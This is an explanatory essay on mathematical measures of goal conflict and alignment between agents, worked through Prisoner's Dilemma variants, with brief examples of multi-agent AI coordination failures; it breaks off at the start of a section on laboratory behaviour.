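# Measuring goal conflict in multi-agent systems: mathematical models of misalignment and their explanatory limits

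## What does it mean for agents' goals to conflict?

Agents' goals conflict to the extent that one agent getting what it wants prevents another from getting what it wants. An agent is anything we can treat as choosing actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, an AI system, or a firm or government treated as a single chooser. Most pairs of agents want neither exactly the same things nor exactly opposite things. Game theorists, political scientists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have proposed formulas for measuring where a pair or a whole population of agents falls between those extremes. The formulas often give different results, partly because their designers meant different things by "conflict".

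### Two people and two caps

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. In one version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. They would both be happiest with two caps and unhappiest with none. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other.

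A utility function turns preferences like these into numbers. Suppose that, for both of them, having no cap is worth 0, keeping one's own cap 1, getting the other's cap in exchange 3, and having both caps 5. Preferred outcomes get higher numbers, and the sizes of the numbers also represent preferences between gambles. Bill would rather have the red cap for certain, which is worth 3, than a coin toss between both caps and none, which is worth 2.5 on average.

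A game is a list of agents, the actions open to each, and the utility each gets from every combination of actions. Here is this one, with Bill's utility first in each cell:

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting". New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses the same four numbers, where 5 is the temptation to defect, 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, 1 the punishment for mutual defection and 0 the sucker's payoff.

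If Rose gives, Bill gets 5 by keeping and 3 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Whatever she does, he does better by keeping, and the same reasoning holds for her, so both keep. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Yet both would have preferred the outcome in which both give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument involves no comparison between Bill's numbers and Rose's.

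Social welfare, a single number summarizing how well all the players do, does require that comparison. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses the average of the players' utilities. By this measure, the swap scores 3, a one-sided gift scores 2.5, and both players keeping their caps scores 1.

Small changes to the story produce the extremes. If the caps are identical and each is worth 2.5 to whoever holds it, a swap leaves both utilities unchanged. The two utilities add up to 5 in every outcome, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and the game is constant-sum. If the caps differ as before, but Bill and Rose each care only about how well the two of them do on average, they get the same utility as each other in every outcome. This makes it a common-payoff game.

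| Outcome | Original game | Identical caps (constant-sum) | Shared concern (common-payoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| Bill gives, Rose keeps | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Bill keeps, Rose gives | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Both keep | 1, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Both players still keep when their caps are identical, for the same reason as before. With shared concern, each does better by giving, whatever the other does, so they swap.

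### Goals, behaviour and losses

Greater conflict between agents' goals does not always mean greater harm. In the game with identical caps, Bill's and Rose's goals are about as opposed as they can be, but their average payoff is 2.5 whatever they do, so their choices can't make the pair worse off overall. In the original game, their goals partly align because both prefer the swap to no swap, yet they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

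*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, uses "conflict" to describe outcomes. When agents' interests partly overlap, any outcome off the Pareto frontier counts as conflict, meaning any outcome that could be made better for someone without making it worse for anyone else. By this definition, it is a conflict if Rose and Bill both keep their caps, but not if Bill ends up with both, because then Rose can gain only at Bill's expense. The survey acknowledges that others use the word more narrowly. Its usage suits a catalogue of failures, but it cannot help much in determining whether opposed goals cause failures, because the definition already includes the failure.

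It is safer to distinguish between divergent goals, conflictful behaviour (what agents do against each other, such as fighting, holding out or sabotage) and the loss the group suffers. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, separates latent conflicts of interest from overt conflictful behaviour. Hausken also complains that the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who proposed an index of conflict in 1970, never gave a general definition of the behaviour his index was supposed to predict. Everyday cases show that goals, behaviour and losses can each vary independently of the other two.

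Two friends both want the last ticket to a concert. They toss a coin and the loser goes home. Their goals were flatly opposed, but neither did anything to the other, and no other arrangement would have left both better off. (It is tempting to say that they "want the same thing". As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, wants of this kind are symmetric without being identical: each friend prefers a different outcome.)

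Agents can act as opponents even when their goals don't conflict. Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, observed that two tennis players oppose each other over who wins while pursuing a common aim, recreation, which their opposition serves. Ackoff's players do want to win, so their goals still diverge somewhat. But two friends who play only for the exercise and don't care about the score both get what they want, even though each tries to defeat the other with every stroke. The sociologists Bartos and Wehr hold that conflict can also originate in hostility alone, without incompatible goals. Feuding neighbours, for example, may continue to fight when they have nothing left to gain from each other, though this generally harms them.

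Agents can cause a loss even when their goals don't conflict. In an example from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a chef's assistant salts a dish during preparation, and the chef, unaware of this, salts it again. Both wanted a well-seasoned dish and neither worked against the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a similar failure between two language models that both had the job of clearing a path for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on American driving conventions, under which cars yield by moving right, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they move left. Each model was competent by its own rules, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the specialised training. No measure of divergent goals would have detected the problem, because the models had the same goal.

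### Up the hierarchy and across it

Bill and Rose are on an equal footing, but in organisations some parties work for others, and Chin and colleagues base their terms on that relationship. They call two goals aligned if actions in pursuit of one contribute to achieving the other, misaligned if such actions jeopardise the other, and irrelevant if they make no difference to it. For example, a truck driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings is irrelevant to the goals of the delivery company that employs him.

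Vertical misalignment occurs between levels of one hierarchy. If the driver decides to steal the truck and its parcels, his goal undermines the company's goal of delivering on time. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal but may have different interests. Horizontal misalignment occurs between parties when neither has authority over the other. For example, one manager, told to cut costs, keeps dismissing staff, while another, told to raise output, keeps hiring. Both serve goals the company really has, but together they create staff turnover that helps nobody. Chin and colleagues also cite two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until a single book cost more than $23 million.

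An agent's conflict with its principal and its conflict with other agents should be measured separately, because a low value for one is little evidence of a low value for the other. Two managers may each serve their company faithfully and still have goals that conflict.

These definitions concern what happens when someone acts on a goal, whereas utility functions rank outcomes, so the two can give different answers. The chef and the assistant have misaligned goals when judged by their actions, since one's salting spoils the other's, and Chin and colleagues classify the case that way. Yet their goals do not diverge at all in the outcomes they want. Similarly, the managers have opposing headcount targets but may agree completely on what they want for the company. Someone has to choose the level at which to describe a goal before any formula can produce a number, and that choice can determine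 whether the goals count as conflicting. The answer can also change over time. A sub-goal of delivering a load by road may serve the company well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, when the weather has closed the road.

### What should a measure do?

People who design measures of conflict usually start by listing the properties the measure should have. Their lists overlap, and some of the properties are hard to satisfy together.

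Almost everyone wants a measure of conflict to be lowest in common-payoff games and highest in constant-sum games. Most also want it to stay the same when a player's utilities are rescaled, because a utility function has no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying all of Bill's utilities by ten, or adding three to each, leaves his preferences over outcomes and gambles unchanged, so any change in the conflict score would come only from the choice of scale.

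These demands are incompatible if taken literally. Doubling Bill's utilities in the game with identical caps changes the totals for the four outcomes to 7.5, 5, 10 and 7.5. The game is no longer constant-sum, although Bill and Rose disagree exactly as much as before. Sourbut and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the extremes in terms of preferences: two players are perfectly aligned if and only if their preferences are identical, and perfectly misaligned if and only if their preferences are opposite. For larger groups they define only perfect alignment, which seems right because three agents cannot all have opposite preferences. If Ann's preferences are the opposite of Ben's, and Ben's are the opposite of Carl's, then Ann and Carl have the same preferences.

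Rescaling is a bigger problem for measures that use welfare, because it can change which outcome has the highest welfare. Multiplying Bill's utilities in the original game by ten makes average welfare highest, at 25, when he keeps both caps, with the mutual swap second at 16.5. Sourbut and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement for measures that concern a whole group. These need only stay the same under changes to the utilities that preserve the welfare ranking of outcomes, while measures comparing one agent with its principal must stay the same under any change that preserves each party's preferences. The weaker requirement is sensible if the sizes of the utilities record how much each party has at stake, since a group measure should then respond to them, but not if the sizes are an accident of how somebody filled in the table.

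One could also ask for more invariance than this, and the result is instructive. Adding an amount to Bill's utilities that depends only on what Rose does can never alter his best reply, so it leaves every Nash equilibrium where it was. Subtract 3 from his utilities wherever Rose gives, add 2 wherever she keeps, and adjust hers in the same way according to what he does. The original table turns into this:

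| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Bill keeps** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The adjustment has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a common-payoff game in which keeping both caps at home is the best outcome for everyone. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) treats such adjustments systematically and finds one game that counts as both common-payoff and zero-sum (constant-sum with a total of zero). This overlap is not a defect in a study of equilibria, but it makes the adjusted games unusable for measuring conflict, because the adjustment has removed each player's stake in what the other does.

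*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial language models cooperated at substantially different rates when the experimenters multiplied every payoff by the same positive constant, which in theory should make no difference. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score in both cases, so it cannot account for the change. One could fairly object that the numbers in a prompt are not the model's utilities, but then we still need to specify what its utilities are.

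Designers of conflict measures disagree about whether A's score with respect to B may differ from B's with respect to A. Ackoff's measure, which allows this, takes the expected value of A's situation with B present and subtracts its value with B absent. A positive result means B cooperates with A, and a negative result means B is in conflict with A. Suppose Bill keeps his cap and Rose gives him hers. Alone, each would have had one cap and a utility of 1. Rose's presence raises Bill's utility to 5, a gain of 4, and Bill's presence lowers hers to 0, a loss of 1. Ackoff calls the difference between the two figures exploitation, which a single score for the pair would not show.

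A measure of alignment can describe either the game or one way of playing it. In the same example, Ackoff's figures would have been 2 in each direction if both players had given and 0 if both had kept, although the table of utilities is the same in each case. Sourbut and colleagues want alignment to be a property of the game, and they treat how well the agents play it separately, as capability. They considered counting only the outcomes that self-interested players might actually reach, since disagreement over the rest could seem irrelevant. They decided against it because how a game turns out does not change how far the players' preferences agree. As a result, outcomes that nobody would ever reach can affect the score.

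Measuring how agents play has a different drawback. In the game with identical caps, Rose can still give hers to Bill, which is the best thing she could do for him. If she does, a formula that scores her conduct will rate her as fully aligned with him, even though the game was meant to represent the opposite end of the scale.

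## How can conflict between two players be read from their payoffs?

Rose's gift cannot change a score that depends only on the payoff table. Researchers have devised many such scores. Some measure how far the players' demands clash, others whether their payoffs rise and fall together, and others how far the best total falls short of what both players would like. The scores give different results for how much conflict there is between Bill and Rose, and some change when only the units change.

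### Demands that no outcome satisfies

Axelrod set out his index in *Conflict of Interest* (1970) with bargaining in mind. Two parties negotiate, either can veto any deal, and if they fail to agree they get a predetermined fallback. If one deal gives both parties their best possible payoff, they have no conflict of interest. Otherwise, the more of their joint demands cannot be met, the greater the conflict.

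Axelrod's index measures conflict as a share of an area on a graph, with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical. The fallback and the point at which both players would get their best payoff at once are opposite corners of a rectangle. Hausken calls these corners the threat point and the outmost point. Each point in the rectangle is a pair of demands, one from each player. An outcome satisfies a pair if it gives each player at least what they demand. The index is the share of the rectangle's area made up of pairs that no outcome satisfies.

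Hausken writes this out for games with two equilibria: (a₁, a₂), which player 1 prefers, and (b₁, b₂), which player 2 prefers. With the threat point at (t₁, t₂) and the outmost point at (A₁, B₂), the index is

c = [(A₁ − b₁)(B₂ − a₂) + (A₁ − a₁)(a₂ − t₂) + (b₁ − t₁)(B₂ − b₂)] / [(A₁ − t₁)(B₂ − t₂)]

The denominator is the area of the whole rectangle. The numerator is the total area of three smaller rectangles that cover the unsatisfied part. In Hausken's example, the equilibria are (4, 3) and (3, 4), the threat point is (1, 2) and the outmost point is (6, 5). The whole rectangle has an area of 5 × 3 = 15 and the three smaller ones have areas of 6, 2 and 2, so the index is 10/15, or 2/3.

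The 6 and the 5 come from an extra strategy that each player has. If player 2 uses hers, player 1 can get 6 while she gets only her threat-point payoff of 2, and player 1's extra strategy can do the same for her. Neither outcome is an equilibrium. Take the extra strategies away and each player's best payoff is 4, the rectangle shrinks to 3 × 2 = 6, and an area of only 1 remains unsatisfied. The index falls from 2/3 to 1/6, although both equilibria and the threat point are where they were. Hausken argues that the larger figure is misleading because neither player could reasonably hope for a payoff that the other has no reason to grant. (He also thinks that Axelrod's index moves the wrong way when holding out becomes cheaper, but that is a claim about behaviour.)

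The formula does not apply directly to Bill and Rose's game, which has only one equilibrium, but the graph does. Neither player can hold the other below 1, so the threat point is (1, 1). Each player's best payoff is 5, so the rectangle between the threat point and (5, 5) has an area of 16. The swap satisfies all demands of up to 3 each, which cover an area of 4. Dividing the remaining area of 12 by 16 gives an index of 3/4.

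But Bill gets 5 only if Rose gets 0, and if Rose had a veto, she would refuse and take her 1. If we count only demands that the other player would not veto, neither can hope for more than the swap, and the index drops to 0. If we also allow settlements by lottery, Bill can hope for more than 3. A lottery that gives him both caps with probability 2/3 and a swap otherwise is worth 4.33 to him on average and exactly 1 to Rose. The index is then 2/5. All three values come from the same idea and the same table, so anyone who reports the index has to say which aspirations they allowed.

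The index does have the advantage of being a ratio of areas, so multiplying Bill's utilities by ten stretches the satisfied and unsatisfied parts equally and leaves the index unchanged. It also suits bargaining, the setting it came from. Malouf and Roth (1981) found in *Disagreement in Bargaining* that it predicted how long bargainers took to agree, though not how often they failed to agree.

### Payoffs that rise and fall together

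Another approach is to use the ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures whether outcomes that are good for Bill tend to be good or bad for Rose, on a scale from −1 to +1. If all four outcomes count equally, each player has an average payoff of 2.25, and the calculation is as follows.

| Outcome | Bill, relative to his average | Rose, relative to hers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
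| Bill gives, Rose keeps | −2.25 | 2.75 | −6.1875 |
| Bill keeps, Rose gives | 2.75 | −2.25 | −6.1875 |
| Both keep | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.5625 |

The products add up to −10.25. Each player's squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69. The two one-sided outcomes contribute most to the sum of products because in each, one player does very well and the other very badly.

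If every outcome has some weight, the correlation is +1 exactly when one player's utilities are a positive rescaling of the other's, so their preferences are identical. It is −1 exactly when they are a negative rescaling, so their preferences are opposite. Correlation therefore satisfies the definition of the two extremes that Sourbut and colleagues proposed, and like Axelrod's index it does not depend on the units of utility.

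If the four outcomes are weighted equally, the correlation between the players' payoffs in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma can fall almost anywhere between −1 and 0. It is −0.8 for the matrix in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, a social psychology experiment. It is only −0.07 when the payoffs are 3.1, 3, 0.1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the temptation to defect is tiny compared with what the players gain by cooperating. Knowing that a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore little help in judging how strongly the players' interests conflict.

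In 1978, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut derived nearly the same number using a method that shows where the conflict comes from. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) explains their method, which breaks each person's payoffs into three components. Reflexive control (RC) is the average effect of a person's own choice on their own payoff. Fate control (FC) is the average effect of the partner's choice on that payoff. Behaviour control (BC) is the effect of the two choices matching.

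Bill averages 1.5 when he gives and 3 when he keeps, so his reflexive control is −1.5. He averages 4 when Rose gives and 0.5 when she keeps, which makes his fate control 3.5. He averages 2 when their choices match and 2.5 when they don't, for a behaviour control of −0.5. Rose's figures are the same. Kelley and Thibaut's index of correspondence combines them, with B for Bill and R for Rose:

IC = 2(RC_B × FC_R + FC_B × RC_R + BC_B × BC_R) / (RC_B² + FC_B² + BC_B² + RC_R² + FC_R² + BC_R²)

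The first product concerns Bill's choice alone. Giving lowers his own payoff by 1.5 and raises Rose's by 3.5, so the product is negative. The second product does the same for Rose's choice. The numerator is 2(−5.25 − 5.25 + 0.25) = −20.5 and the denominator is 29.5, which gives −0.69 again.

Across four equally weighted outcomes, the three components vary independently, so a player's variance is a quarter of the sum of that player's squared components, and the covariance is a quarter of the sum of the products. The index is therefore twice the covariance divided by the sum of the variances. Borden remarks that it resembles a correlation coefficient. Correlation divides the covariance by the geometric mean of the two variances, while the index divides it by their arithmetic mean, so the two measures agree when the players' payoffs vary by the same amount and differ otherwise. Multiplying Bill's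 utilities by ten leaves the correlation at −0.69 but shrinks the index to −0.14. That is reasonable only if Bill really has ten times as much at stake, since little of the variation in his payoffs would then be matched by variation in hers.

The index applies to any two people whose choices affect each other. Kelley later built a theory of close relationships on this work, and Borden works through a case in which two partners rate their satisfaction with each way of dividing the cleaning of their apartment. She most wants them to clean together, while he most wants her to do it, and the index is +0.16. In Kelley's theory, partners then re-rate the outcomes in light of each other's feelings, which raises the index to +0.61 in Borden's illustration. Borden questions whether the earlier, selfish ratings describe a real stage in anyone's thinking or are only a useful fiction. Either way, whoever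 calculates the index has to choose which ratings to use, and the choice can change the result. Bill and Rose's index went from −0.69 to +1 when they came to care only about how well the two of them did on average, even though the caps and the room were the same.

### Which outcomes count?

There is rarely a good reason to weight every outcome equally, convenient as it is, and in Bill and Rose's game different weights can produce any correlation from −1 to +1. If the two always make the same choice, only the swap and the double refusal have any weight, so Bill and Rose do well or badly together and the correlation is +1. If exactly one of them gives each time, the correlation is −1. If each independently gives nine times in ten, it is −0.88, and if each gives one time in ten, it is −0.51. If both always keep, as the standard analysis predicts, neither payoff varies and the correlation is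 undefined.

Outcomes that nobody would choose can also distort the correlation. Suppose Bill can also burn down the room with matches, which is worth −10 to each player whatever Rose does. He never will, because keeping his cap is always better for him. But the game now has six outcomes instead of four, and with equal weights the correlation rises from −0.69 to +0.88, even though the dispute over the caps hasn't changed. Listing "burn it down with a lighter" as a separate option raises it to +0.92. Conversely, a game whose players agree about every outcome they might realistically reach can get a negative score because they disagree about disasters that both would avoid.

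The +0.88 has some justification, because Bill and Rose do agree about most of what could now happen. Sourbut and colleagues kept unreachable outcomes in their own measures for this sort of reason. But counting the lighter is hard to defend, because it adds only a line to the table.

Adding the matches also changes Axelrod's index. Bill can now hold Rose to a payoff of −10, which adds a large area of modest demands that are easy to satisfy. In the version where the index started at 3/4, it falls to 0.23. For this index, at least, one could argue that an option nobody would carry out still matters, because Bill might threaten to use it.

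Correlation is still used despite these problems, and recent work states the weights explicitly. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) defines alignment as the correlation between the objectives of someone affected by a decision and those of whoever controls it, calculated under a "declared probability measure" over the relevant situations. Where an objective is constant, the correlation is undefined, so Farzulla calls for a measure of distance instead. The paper also warns that an experimenter can label a condition "opposition" even when the objectives are not negatively correlated over the situations the agents can reach. Declaring the weights allows readers to try others, but does not show that the chosen weights are right.

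In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) weight situations by how often they occur in play. They trained AI agents to work together in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen, and had a language model write programs that gave each agent extra rewards to guide its learning. Their "incentive alignment" is the correlation between two agents' extra rewards across all the time steps of an episode, averaged over all pairs of agents. It excludes the main reward for completing the task, which the agents share equally and which would raise the correlation. Because every time step counts equally, a situation that never occurs, such as a fire nobody starts, doesn't affect the score. The score therefore depends on the agents' conduct as well as their incentives, and the same reward program could score differently once the agents had learned to play another way.

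The problem does not arise when the correlation belongs to a process that generates games. *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games* draws each pair of payoffs from a bell-shaped distribution with a chosen correlation, then studies the effects of that choice. A correlation of −1 produces zero-sum games, 0 produces unrelated payoffs and +1 produces identical ones. This works well for theory, but anyone measuring the conflict in a single payoff table still has to choose weights.

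### A shared part and an opposed part

The previous measures show how much conflict there is without separating it from the agreement. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, do separate them. If A is player 1's payoff and B is player 2's, then in every outcome

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

In the first part each player gets half the sum of the two payoffs, so they want exactly the same thing. In the second, each gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. For Bill and Rose the split looks like this:

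| Outcome | Original game | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Bill gives, Rose keeps | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Bill keeps, Rose gives | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both keep | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the sum of a common-payoff game (the shared part) and a constant-sum game (the opposed part). The shared part is the game Bill and Rose would play if each cared only about the average of their two payoffs. The opposed part is the game with identical caps, with 2.5 subtracted from every payoff.

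With equal weights, the shared payoff has a variance of 0.5625 and the opposed payoff a variance of 3.125. The shared part therefore accounts for 15.3% of the total and the opposed part for 84.7%. Subtract one share from the other and the result is −0.69. This holds for any two-player game, because the covariance of the two players' payoffs equals the shared variance minus the opposed variance, and the players' own variances add up to twice the total of the two. So the index of correspondence is

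(shared variance − opposed variance) / (shared variance + opposed variance)

and a score of −0.69 says that opposition accounts for a little over five times as much of the variation as common interest does. Overlaps like this are common in the field. Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, compared the many formulas that researchers have built from that game's payoffs and found that many which look different are mathematically the same, leaving six basic families.

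Kalai and Kalai wanted to know what settlement two players should reach if they can sign contracts and pay each other, not how to score their conflict. Their main example shows how the split is useful. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and if they choose the same place they divide its customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport.

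Kalai and Kalai take the best outcome in the shared part, which is worth $340 to each vendor, and adjust it by what each could secure if they played the opposed part as a contest. The first vendor would gain $100 in that contest and the second would lose $100, so the settlement is $440 for the first and $240 for the second. To reach it, the first vendor sells at the beach, makes $600 and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport. For Bill and Rose, the settlement under the same procedure is the swap with no payment, since neither has an advantage in the opposed part.

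With equal weights, the vendors' index of correspondence is −0.02, which means their interests conflict about as much as they coincide. Yet a contract would earn them $280 more in total. A near-zero score can occur when there is both a large shared gain and a large dispute over who gets it, and the split shows both.

Kalai and Kalai justify their settlement partly by the axiom that adding a redundant strategy must not change it. Bill's lighter is redundant in this sense, so adding it leaves the settlement the same. It does change the ratio of variances, because that measure has the same weighting problem as correlation.

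The split also requires a common unit, such as dollars, because it subtracts one player's payoff from the other's. If we multiply Bill's utilities by ten, the "opposed part" of a mutual swap rises from 0 to 13.5, as if he had gained at her expense. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, state this requirement and limit their theory to players who value outcomes in money and can make side payments. That excludes many conflicts, including some in which the parties would find an offer of payment offensive.

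### The best total and each player's best

It is possible to avoid weights altogether by looking only at the best outcomes. Whatever the players do, their total payoff cannot exceed the best total that the game allows. That is the coordination inequality. And the best total cannot exceed the sum of the payoffs that the players would get if each had their own favourite outcome at once, which is the alignment inequality. If Bill and Rose both keep their caps, the three figures are

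2 ≤ 6 ≤ 10

The players get a total of 2, while the best possible total is 6. They lose the difference through the way they play, and the swap would recover it. Their individual best payoffs are 5 each, which add up to 10. No outcome gives both of them 5, so the gap between 6 and 10 remains however well they play. The alignment score is the best total minus the sum of the individual bests, here 6 − 10 = −4.

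If Bill and Rose care only about their average, both like the swap best and the score is 6 − 6 = 0. If the caps are identical, the score is 5 − 10 = −5, but the first gap is always zero because every outcome has the same total. The inequalities therefore separate the group's loss from the conflict between its members' goals, which a correlation cannot do, and they work for any number of players.

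Bill's matches don't affect this score, because nobody's best outcome involves a fire, but an unlikely windfall can. Suppose Rose could sign her house over to Bill, although she never would, and that this would be worth 50 to him and −60 to her. The best total is still 6, but Bill's favourite outcome is now worth 50, so the score falls to 6 − 55 = −49. A perfect score of 0 requires only that one outcome is best for everybody, so two players can get it even if they disagree about the ranking of all the other outcomes.

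Rescaling causes the most trouble. Adding a constant to Bill's utilities doesn't change the score, because it raises both terms by the same amount. But if we multiply his utilities by ten, the highest total comes from Bill having both caps instead of from the swap. The best total is then 50 and the sum of the individual bests is 55, so the score changes from −4 to −5. Multiplying both players' utilities by ten gives −40. Dividing by the sum of the differences between each player's best and worst payoffs would turn the original −4 into −0.4, whatever unit the players share. But we would still have to know how big Bill's unit is compared with Rose's.

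All of these scores are symmetric between Bill and Rose, so none can show the exploitation that Ackoff's subtraction reveals. Kelley and Thibaut's components do show who affects whom, but the index combines them. The table gives the scores for the three versions of the caps game and for the original with Bill's utilities multiplied by ten. The values for Axelrod's index assume that each player can demand up to their best payoff and that lotteries are excluded.

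| Measure | Original game | Shared concern (common-payoff) | Identical caps (constant-sum) | Original, Bill's utilities × 10 | Needs weights for outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's index (higher means more conflict) | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Correlation | −0.69 | +1 | −1 | −0.69 | Yes |
| Index of correspondence, or shared minus opposed share of variance | −0.69 | +1 | −1 | −0.14 | Yes |
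| Best total minus sum of individual bests | −4 | 0 | −5 | −5 | No |

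## Does a conflict score predict what two players will do?

Axelrod meant his index to predict behaviour. He proposed that, other things being equal, the more two parties' interests conflict, the more likely they are to act against each other. Hausken accepts that this claim is clear in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where acting against the other player means defecting, but argues that it can fail when two players are struggling over which of two agreements to reach. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, conflict scores predict behaviour with some success, though for reasons that a table of money payoffs does not show.

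### When holding out becomes cheaper

Suppose two firms need a common technical standard, one of Hausken's examples of such a struggle. Each firm gets 4 if both use its own standard and 3 if both use the other's. Each can hold out for its own standard or give in. If both hold out, each gets t, which is less than 3. Either common standard is a Nash equilibrium.

Axelrod's conflict index for the firms is 1/(4 − t)². If its rival holds out, a firm loses 3 − t by holding out too, so the index rises as this loss shrinks. Axelrod reasons that a firm with little to lose from a failed negotiation has little reason to give in.

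Hausken argues the opposite. A firm insists on its own standard in the hope that the other will give in, which the other has more reason to do when a standoff would hurt it badly. If firm 2 does as well in a standoff as under firm 1's standard, firm 1 should expect it to hold out. Firm 1's best reply is then to give in, so there is no clash.

Hausken traces the disagreement to two sides of conflict. The interest side is how far the players' preferences diverge, judged by what each player gets when the other gets their best payoff and by what compromises are available. The strategic side is what a player could win by challenging the other and how likely the challenge is to succeed. In his view, Axelrod's index covers only the interest side.

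His own measures start from each player's incentive to be stubborn, which is the player's gain from winning multiplied by what the opponent would lose by refusing to go along. In the notation of Axelrod's index, that is (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − t₂) for player 1 and (b₂ − a₂)(b₁ − t₁) for player 2. Dividing each product by their sum gives s₁ and s₂, which Hausken treats as the probabilities that each player holds out. His stubbornness measure of conflict is 4s₁s₂, or four times the chance that both hold out, so it runs from 0 to 1. A player's power is the chance of holding out while the other gives in, which works out at s₁² for player 1 and s₂² for player 2. (A second conflict measure, 16 times the product of the two powers, is just the square of the first.)

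Suppose a standoff is worth 1 to each firm. Hausken's stubbornness measure is then 1, and Axelrod's index is 1/9. If a standoff is instead worth 2 to firm 2 and still worth 1 to firm 1, firm 1 holds out with probability 1/3 and firm 2 with probability 2/3. Firm 2 then wins 4/9 of the time and firm 1 wins 1/9 of the time. Hausken's measure falls to 8/9, while Axelrod's index rises to 1/6.

But Hausken's measure does not always move as his argument requires. If firm 1's standoff payoff now rises to 2 as well, holding out becomes less harmful again, yet the measure goes back up to 1. The measure mostly captures how evenly matched the players are, and it equals 1 whenever the firms are in symmetric positions, however bad a standoff is for them. Hausken endorses a version of this result, holding that two evenly placed players are in full-scale conflict whether they disagree over a penny or a trillion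 dollars.

Ordinary equilibrium analysis can also support Axelrod. Suppose each firm gets 2 if both give in. Besides the two equilibria in which the firms adopt a common standard, the game has one in which they choose at random, each holding out with probability 2/(5 − t).

| Each firm's payoff in a standoff (t) | Axelrod's index | Hausken's stubbornness measure | Chance of a standoff if the firms randomise |
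|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 44% |
| 2.9 | 0.83 | 1 | 91% |

In this equilibrium, standoffs are more frequent when each does less damage, as Axelrod would expect. Hausken assigns his probabilities by definition instead of deriving them from best replies, and he offers no experiments. Malouf and Roth's mixed results on bargaining do not settle the dispute either.

### Lower conflict, higher stakes

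Conflict scores can mislead even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is clear what conflictful behaviour means. Suppose Bill and Rose can each pay 1 to give the other b, where b is more than 1:

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | b − 1, b − 1 | −1, b |
| **Bill keeps** | b, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off by 1 if he keeps his money, and the same is true for Rose. If they both keep their money, each misses out on b − 1.

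With equal weights on the four outcomes, the covariance of the players' payoffs is −b/2 and the variance of each payoff is (b² + 1)/4, so the correlation is −2b/(b² + 1). The table compares this correlation with two other scores. For Axelrod's index, each player can again demand up to their best payoff.

| b | Gain from keeping | Each player's loss if both keep | Payoff correlation | Axelrod's index | Best total minus sum of individual bests |
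|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.75 | −2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | −0.20 | 0.19 | −2 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −2 |

As b grows, measured conflict almost disappears on two of the three scores, while the loss from failing to cooperate grows without limit. When b is large, Bill's payoff depends almost entirely on what Rose does, and hers on what he does. Equal weights make their choices independent, so their payoffs are almost uncorrelated. But a larger b gives neither player a selfish reason to help the other, so purely self-interested players would keep their money in every row.

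If real people behaved like that, none of these scores would predict how they play this game. But people could cooperate more when the conflict score is lower if they give more readily when the benefit is larger.

### What people do in the laboratory

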